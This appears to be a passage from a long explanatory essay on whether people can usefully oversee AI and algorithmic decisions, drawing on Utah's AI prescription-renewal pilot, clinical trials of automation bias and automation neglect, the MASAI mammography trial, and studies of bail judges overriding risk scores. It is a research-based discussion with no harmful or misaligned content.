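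### Utah's prescriptions without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic handles some routine prescription renewals without a doctor. State and federal law do not normally allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

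The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for an AI system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The system checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, new illnesses and laboratory tests. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It sends complicated cases to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

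Human review decreases in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Press accounts differ from this text. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the second phase as a 10 per cent sample. A 10 per cent sample would leave most patients in the second phase without even a later check.

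Under the agreement, Utah will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, if the clinician had no contact with the patient. This reduces the risk that a doctor with no real control becomes a moral crumple zone. Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic is responsible for running and monitoring the system and has malpractice insurance for it. The state receives monthly reports and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

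### Early results

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the results describe an AI working under physician review. Fierce Healthcare reported that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewing about 72 of every 100 requests. Reviewing physicians agreed at once with about 65 of those and asked for more information on most of the rest. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and in about two of them neither physician found renewal appropriate. The AI declined to renew the other 28, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them.

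These figures are encouraging but easy to overrate. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. A second physician checked the first one's objections but apparently not the approvals, so the procedure could correct a mistaken objection but would not catch an AI error that the first physician had missed. Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not know about a symptom it had failed to ask about.

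After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. The office rated the evidence of benefits as not yet robust. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April urged the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on unsuitable drugs for years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.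 If so, the AI's questions may be an improvement on those renewals, but not on a careful reassessment. The pilot needs a comparison with ordinary renewals that includes what happens to patients afterwards.

In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The changes Utah has made include better record requirements, outside validation of the data and the removal of one drug, according to slides from the State of Utah. Utah has also approved a pilot by the company Legion, whose AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. By October, the state also had pilots by Nolla and August AI, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

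Utah and California both make it easier for software to approve than to refuse. A mistaken approval mostly costs an insurer money, but a mistaken renewal can injure the patient, and Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs includes blood thinners and a medicine for irregular heartbeats. Utah's later reviews therefore need to find bad approvals. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1 per cent were wrong, a 10 per cent sample would include on average one of the ten mistakes. Over a year, that could show the state that the system was faulty. For the other nine patients each month, the remaining safeguard would be a pharmacist noticing the problem before handing over the medicine.

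## What trials show about doctors checking AI

The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah agreed with most of them. That could mean the AI was usually right, or that the physicians weren't checking carefully. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by giving doctors some advice that the researchers know is wrong.

A doctor who checks an AI may accept its mistakes, reject its good advice, or gradually lose the skill to tell them apart. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a hospital teaches its doctors to distrust software, they will probably accept fewer mistakes but also override more good advice.

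### Planted mistakes

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a registered randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

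In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 20. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three cases with flawed advice was about twice that gap.

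The trial was small and used written cases. Every physician had access to ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether those with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors. An error rate of 50% is far higher than a hospital would tolerate. The NTSB's point that drivers monitor automation less well as failures become rarer suggests that doctors might catch a smaller share of the errors in a more accurate system.

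An older experiment found even larger effects. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 per cent when the suggestion was correct to 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell further, from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

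### Citations that mislead

Medical chatbots increasingly cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The study's system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook and displays the passages behind its answer. None of its mistakes in the study were planted.

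Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, the physician saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Their use of the advice depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported it:

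| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Overall, when the physicians had the right answer and CORA advised a wrong one, they kept theirs 65 per cent of the time, so they weren't deferring blindly. But when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up their correct answer 15 times out of 23. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians often failed to tell the two apart.

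This is a problem for the FDA's exemption, which relies on clinicians being able to review the basis for software's advice. These physicians had to review that basis passage by passage, and in the 15 cases they seem to have found it reassuring when it should have made them doubt the advice.

The evidence for this is thin. The bottom row of the table covers only 48 decisions. The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so some questions may have been confusing enough to make both the passage and the wrong answer look plausible. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the overall gain may come from thinking twice.

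AI explanations have a mixed record elsewhere too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in incorrect recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, researchers showed physicians a model's reasoning along with its answer. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers on the physicians.

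### Good advice that doctors reject

CORA's users also stuck with a wrong answer in 36 per cent of the cases where CORA's answer was right. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of why doctors underuse good advice. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

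The AI saw only the X-ray and gave a probability for each condition. It was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. When radiologists could see its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve it, which means the radiologists were contributing information that the AI lacked.

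To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence by Bayes' rule. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

log-odds with AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds without AI)

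The ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists' estimated values were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have had. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disease, and the AI supplies new evidence that should multiply the odds by eight. The correct estimate is then 67 per cent. With the weights from the experiment, she would arrive at only 34 per cent.

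Underweighting the AI's predictions should still have left the radiologists slightly better off, because their estimates would have moved in the right direction, though not far enough. But they also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the AI was analysing the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might see a shadow and put the chance of a condition at 50 per cent, when 10 per cent of patients have it. The AI analyses the same shadow and gives 30 per cent. Because 30 is well above 10, she may take this as confirmation and raise her estimate. But she has already counted the shadow, and if 30 is a low score for a patient whose X-ray looks this suspicious, she should lower her estimate.

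The AI's predictions helped radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent, but made them perform worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the scale. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

Doctors follow bad advice from a chatbot, while radiologists give a good classifier too little weight. These findings are compatible because even advice given a quarter of the proper weight can lead someone to abandon a right answer. The form of the advice may also matter, since a chatbot offers a fluent diagnosis and these radiologists saw only a probability.

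The experiment was large, and paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference. But the classifier dates from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for generative AI. They also measured accuracy as agreement with experts, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

### Doctor plus AI against AI alone

Doctors who reject enough good advice from an AI may do worse than the AI would alone. This possibility got a lot of attention after *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial in which fifty physicians diagnosed written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone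 scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Newer trials show better results for doctors working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. The paper also reports 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis, though the underlying studies had substantial risks of bias.

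By a rough calculation from the dermatology study's counts, CORA alone answered about 87.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 82.6 per cent for the physicians who used it. By the same calculation, the physicians would have reached 94 per cent if they had kept all their right answers and accepted all of CORA's right corrections. However, they could not reliably tell whether their own answer or CORA's was right.

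"AI alone" is a slightly misleading label for these comparisons, because someone has already interviewed and examined the patient, decided which facts matter and written them up. That is much of a doctor's work in a clinic, and an AI that does well on a written case may do much worse with a patient who forgets to mention a symptom. The trials are therefore good evidence about who should interpret a written case, but weaker evidence about whether a doctor should see the patient.

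### After the AI is switched off

Doctors can only check an AI if they keep the skill to work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. After the centres introduced it, it was active on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors had become used to it.

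In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, working without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

According to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune, the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that overreliance was part of the cause. A change in habits seems more likely than such experienced doctors forgetting how to recognise an adenoma within three months. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used a detection system.

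But the study was observational, and Zhou lists several reasons for caution. The earlier and later patients differed in sex and use of sedation, and adjusting for such differences may not have removed their influence. It is also unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

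The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal about this kind of software. Patients also generally benefit while the AI is on. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 per cent without.

Unaided searching would still matter if a hospital always left the AI on, because it is how a doctor finds a polyp that the software failed to mark. A decline in this skill would be hard to notice, since the AI would keep the overall detection rate high. The Polish study is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it does not yet prove that AI makes it worse.

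### Judging first and warning lights

One popular proposal is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Physicians in the dermatology study did this and still gave up correct answers. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment, radiologists also read every X-ray alone first. Across the experiment's designs, the researchers found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality. In their 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues found benefits whether the AI's opinion came first or second. The evidence that judging first improves accuracy is therefore weak, but recording that judgement also lets a hospital see afterwards how often a doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one.

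Warnings about doubtful advice look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians evaluated six cases, and three of the model's recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

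The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, but the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The trial also does not show how much of the benefit came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure. It may overstate how well the method works, because the errors were planted. Other models have a good chance of noticing an error that a researcher inserted into one model's answer, but they might share a mistake the model made itself, and the light would then be green.

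Displaying uncertainty is not enough. The radiologists saw the AI's exact probabilities, and the uncertain ones worsened their performance. A traffic light may work better because it shows a doctor where to look harder, without leaving her to combine a probability with her own view, which is difficult.

### Dividing the cases

Hospitals can also avoid asking doctors to check the AI on every case. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate which X-rays should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The answer depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should read about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI would handle the cases where it is confident, and radiologists would handle the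 uncertain ones.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated this for one condition at a time and did not test it in a clinic. They also warn that radiologists might behave differently once they knew the AI had already removed certain cases.

The best clinical evidence for dividing cases comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening or an AI group. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

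Its main measure was *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, and by that standard the new method was no worse.

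Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI, but chance could explain that difference. The other results are firmer. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. The university also reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. That is equivalent to about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two, so only a small minority of women had a second reader.

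MASAI is stronger evidence than the experiments with written cases because it followed real patients for two years and tested the whole arrangement. Its results would include any harm from radiologists looking less carefully at mammograms with low scores. However, the trial cannot separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images, or show how often a radiologist caught the software's mistakes.

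In MASAI, people set the rule for assigning readers in advance and then checked whether it worked. This is a form of *institutional oversight*, meaning control by bodies that decide how a system may be used. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports replacing the second reader on low-risk scans but does not show whether software could safely replace the first.

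## Bail judges who overrule a risk score: the accuracy cost of human override

American bail judges decide case by case whether to follow an algorithm, unlike in the Swedish screening trial, where a rule set in advance determined which mammograms got a second reader. After an arrest, the judge chooses whether the defendant waits for trial at home, has to pay to leave jail, or stays there. Some courts give the judge a recommendation and a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge can override the recommendation for almost any reason, and economists have measured the effects of these overrides.

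### When an override improves accuracy

Suppose a decision has only two options, so that departing from a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. If people override a share *o* of all decisions, and the algorithm was wrong in a share *p* of those, accuracy changes by

*o* × *p* − *o* × (1 − *p*) = *o*(2*p* − 1)

Suppose an algorithm gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and people override 100 of its decisions. If 30 of those overrides correct a mistake and the other 70 replace a right answer with a wrong one, 860 cases end up right. These people are fairly good at spotting errors, since 100 random overrides would correct only about ten. Accuracy still falls, because overrides improve it only if more than half of them are right, which is hard to achieve when the algorithm is rarely wrong.

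The break-even point moves if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If correcting a mistake prevents harm *B* and introducing one causes harm *C*, overrides do more good than harm when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). Suppose a court thinks that releasing someone who then commits a crime is four times as bad as jailing someone who would have behaved. A judge who jails people against the algorithm's advice then needs to be right more than 20 per cent of the time, while one who releases people against its advice needs to be right more than 80 per cent of the time. The 100 overrides, of which 30 were correct, would be a net benefit if the judge had jailed all 100 people and a large net harm if she had released them.

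### Judges and algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most detailed study, covering 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system based on factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, and it recommended detaining about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted under five minutes.

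Counting good and bad overrides would be misleading, because most defendants appear in court and avoid arrest whatever their score. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, about 71 per cent of the people whom judges released against the algorithm's advice did so, but releasing everyone would look good by this count too. A judge who releases fewer people will also tend to see less misconduct, even if she is no better at predicting it.

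Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 83 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does would release the same people, even if she is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers. Any difference in misconduct then comes from which defendants she released rather than how many.

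Some of those 83 people were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether all, some or none of the jailed defendants would have behaved well.

The court's rota helped the researchers estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so for people arrested at the same time and place, the choice of judge was close to random, and different judges saw similar defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, her results show how risky that whole group is, including people her colleagues would have jailed. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the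 line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for a range of risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at every judge's release rate.

In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, although the plausible range for that figure is about 42 to 97 per cent. The abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same 90 and 10 per cent and also describes most judges' overrides as no better than random.

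The working paper claims that releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9 to 14.7 per cent. But the number of incidents would probably have risen, from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, because more people would have been free. The difference between the two misconduct rates is also not much bigger than the standard error of the 14.7 figure.

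### What the better judges knew

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues split them into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so it was broader than the 10 per cent who beat the algorithm. Its overall misconduct rate was still 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's would have been, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

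The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. The researchers then built a model of each group's decisions using only the information the algorithm had. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups probably came from facts the algorithm did not use.

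The written report contained some of these facts, such as the defendant's address and a court officer's notes about threats or mental illness. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts were weak predictors of risk. They were more willing to release people for whom the officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though this predicted misconduct. In a survey answered by 28 judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on demographic factors, especially race.

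The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Experience, politics and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger one.

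Better prediction may explain only part of the stronger judges' advantage. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges more often required money. If treatment or supervision prevented some misconduct, the stronger judges did better partly by changing what defendants did after release, which an algorithm that only ranks people by risk can't do.

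### A recommendation changes who takes the blame

So far, an override has meant that the judge disagrees with the algorithm about a defendant or about how many people to release. Judges also have to consider what happens to them if they are wrong. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that only lenient mistakes are visible. If a released defendant commits a crime, people may blame the judge. If she jails someone who would have behaved, nobody can find out.

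*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested whether a recommendation affects judges' bail decisions separately from the risk prediction behind it. In early 2011, court officers in Kentucky could already tell judges by telephone whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. That June, a new law introduced a recommendation of no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the risk scoring stayed the same. If judges cared only about the prediction, the recommendation should have made little difference, because it contained no new information about the defendant.

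In Albright's model, a judge demands money if

chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct

where both costs are costs to the judge. Suppose she thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a defendant will misbehave if she asks for no money, and a 50 per cent chance that demanding money will keep him in jail. If detaining him costs her 2 units of criticism and visible misconduct costs her 10, demanding money costs 1 on average and not demanding it costs 1.5. She demands money. Now the legislature recommends leniency and takes some of the blame if things go wrong, so misconduct costs her only 6. Leniency then costs 0.9, and she changes her decision without changing her view of the defendant.

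Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it, before and after the law. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in these borderline cases. The estimate accounts for the law's other requirement, that judges consider the risk level, which they had previously used in about 80 per cent of cases. The result fits the theory about blame but does not prove it, since some judges may have thought they should do what the legislature asked.

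Judges still often overrode the recommendation, which they could do with a couple of words, such as "flight risk". The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that following every recommendation would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only four, from 63 to 67 per cent. This is compatible with Albright's larger effect because she measured whether judges required money bail, and some defendants had already been paying it to get released.

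*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to accept recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct hardly changed. A low override rate therefore doesn't show that judges agree with the algorithm, since they may follow it because overriding it has become riskier for them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) suggest that algorithms could withhold some recommendations, so that people don't follow them merely to avoid the consequences of deviating.

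Kentucky's recommendation was a political choice as well as a prediction. About 90 per cent of defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges had been giving only 32 per cent bail without money. The legislature set the cut-off for leniency at 14 points on a 24-point scale, when a cut-off of about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Either cut-off could have used the same risk scores, so a judge who overrode the recommendation might have accepted the prediction but disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to tolerate.

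### Hiring decisions and laboratory experiments

Evidence from hiring also suggests that human overrides can make decisions worse. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found in a 2018 paper, cited by Angelova and colleagues, that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires. In the bail study, however, judges' override rates did not predict their performance. A limit on overrides might therefore help an employer whose managers override too often, but its value is less clear in a court where good and bad judges override at about the same rate.

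A better algorithm does not necessarily solve the problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. The recruiters with the better AI seem to have trusted it too much, while the managers in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study trusted the recommendations too little. Doctors make both mistakes in medical trials.

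*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

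*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a pattern that the average hides. The combination usually beat both people and the AI where people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse where the AI was better. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks such as creating content showed gains. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. Under the override formula, people would lose those four points if they overrode the AI in a fifth of cases and were right in 40 per cent of those overrides. They would be choosing cases better than at random, since the AI was wrong in 27 per cent overall, but more than half of their overrides would have to be right to improve on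 the AI's accuracy.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the same researchers' analysis with many studies of newer, generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone, with *g* = 0.53 across 1,955 results. Only 171 results also tested the AI by itself, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). So the problem does not seem to be confined to older systems. But results varied enormously between studies, so a particular court or company cannot use these averages to predict what will happen if it lets people override its software.

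### Is misconduct the right target?

A judge who seems to do badly might be pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violent crime rather than missed court dates. To check this, Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and got similar results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

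They also checked whether the weaker judges were sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness. For about a third of judges, the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct was smaller than the algorithm's. But the more accurate judges tended to be fairer too, so fairness is unlikely to explain the weaker judges' results.

These checks are convincing for this city, where the law tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they don't settle whether the law is right. An arrest is not proof of a crime, and it depends partly on where the police are looking. People may miss court because they are hiding or because they can't get time off work. Jail also harms some people more than others. McKay describes a Kentucky man, Keith White, who spent 83 days in jail because he could not pay $7,500, and notes that people can lose their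 jobs after even a few days in jail. If two defendants are equally risky but only one has small children at home, many people would want the judge to treat them differently, but the comparison with the algorithm would not count this in the judge's favor.

Comparing judges at a fixed release rate also does not address how many people to jail. The study's own estimates suggest that this choice matters more than accuracy. Using the algorithm at judges' existing release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year, worth $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would have freed about 1,950 more people a year, with gains of some $58 million in earnings and government benefits. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil argues in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* that who should be in jail before trial is a philosophical and political question. The bail study's evidence that judges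 are bad at predicting misconduct does not settle how much misconduct is worth accepting to keep a person free.

The result is even harder to apply to sentencing, where judges may legitimately consider punishment and rehabilitation as well as risk. A sentencing judge who departs from a risk score may be right about the sentence even if her prediction is less accurate than the score.

### Removing judges, selecting them or limiting overrides

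On accuracy alone, the average result favours automating these bail decisions. A simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, described in The Living Library's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, suggests that a better algorithm could cut jail populations by 42 per cent without increasing crime. Kentucky tried a simpler policy, automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that this reduced total hours in detention by 43 per cent. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests did not rise significantly. Many people would accept that trade-off, but the simulation suggested that jail populations could fall without a trade-off in crime.

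Full automation would also lose the contribution of the judges who beat the algorithm. Their advantage does seem to last, since the correlation between judges' performance in earlier and later cases was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the top 10 per cent reliably, so a court that tried to keep only its six best judges out of 62 would probably choose some of the wrong ones.

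Limiting the reasons for overriding makes more sense than capping the number of overrides. A cap would be easier to run, but it would stop good overrides along with bad ones. A court could instead require the judge to name a fact that the algorithm did not use and that past cases have shown to be relevant. A note that the defendant had threatened a witness might qualify, but an out-of-state address would not. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to concentrate on such facts or adding them to the algorithm. Either could preserve some of what the better judges know without the court having to identify those judges.

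The court would then have to check whether the permitted reasons were good. This is fairly easy when a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, because the court can see what happens next. When she jails someone the algorithm would have released, no outcome shows that she was wrong. A court that learned only from visible mistakes would therefore keep finding reasons to release fewer people. To judge the detentions fairly, it would have to compare the jailed defendants with similar defendants whom other judges released, as the researchers did.

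## A right to a human decision: reasons to keep people in charge of a more accurate machine

On accuracy alone, most bail judges should stop overruling the algorithm. But people often want a human to decide even when a machine makes fewer mistakes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate.

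*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the law professor Aziz Huq, asks what could justify a right to have a person rather than a machine decide when the state grants a benefit or coerces someone. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation already gives people a version of this right. Huq concludes that no argument supports such a right in general.

A hypothetical housing agency decides 100,000 applications a year. Its software alone would get 2,000 of them wrong, refusing 1,000 eligible families and accepting 1,000 ineligible ones. If officials decided every case with the software's advice, they would get 2,600 wrong, refusing 1,400 eligible families and accepting 1,200 ineligible ones. Human control would therefore add 600 errors a year, and its defenders need a reason that justifies them.

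### Reasons and blame

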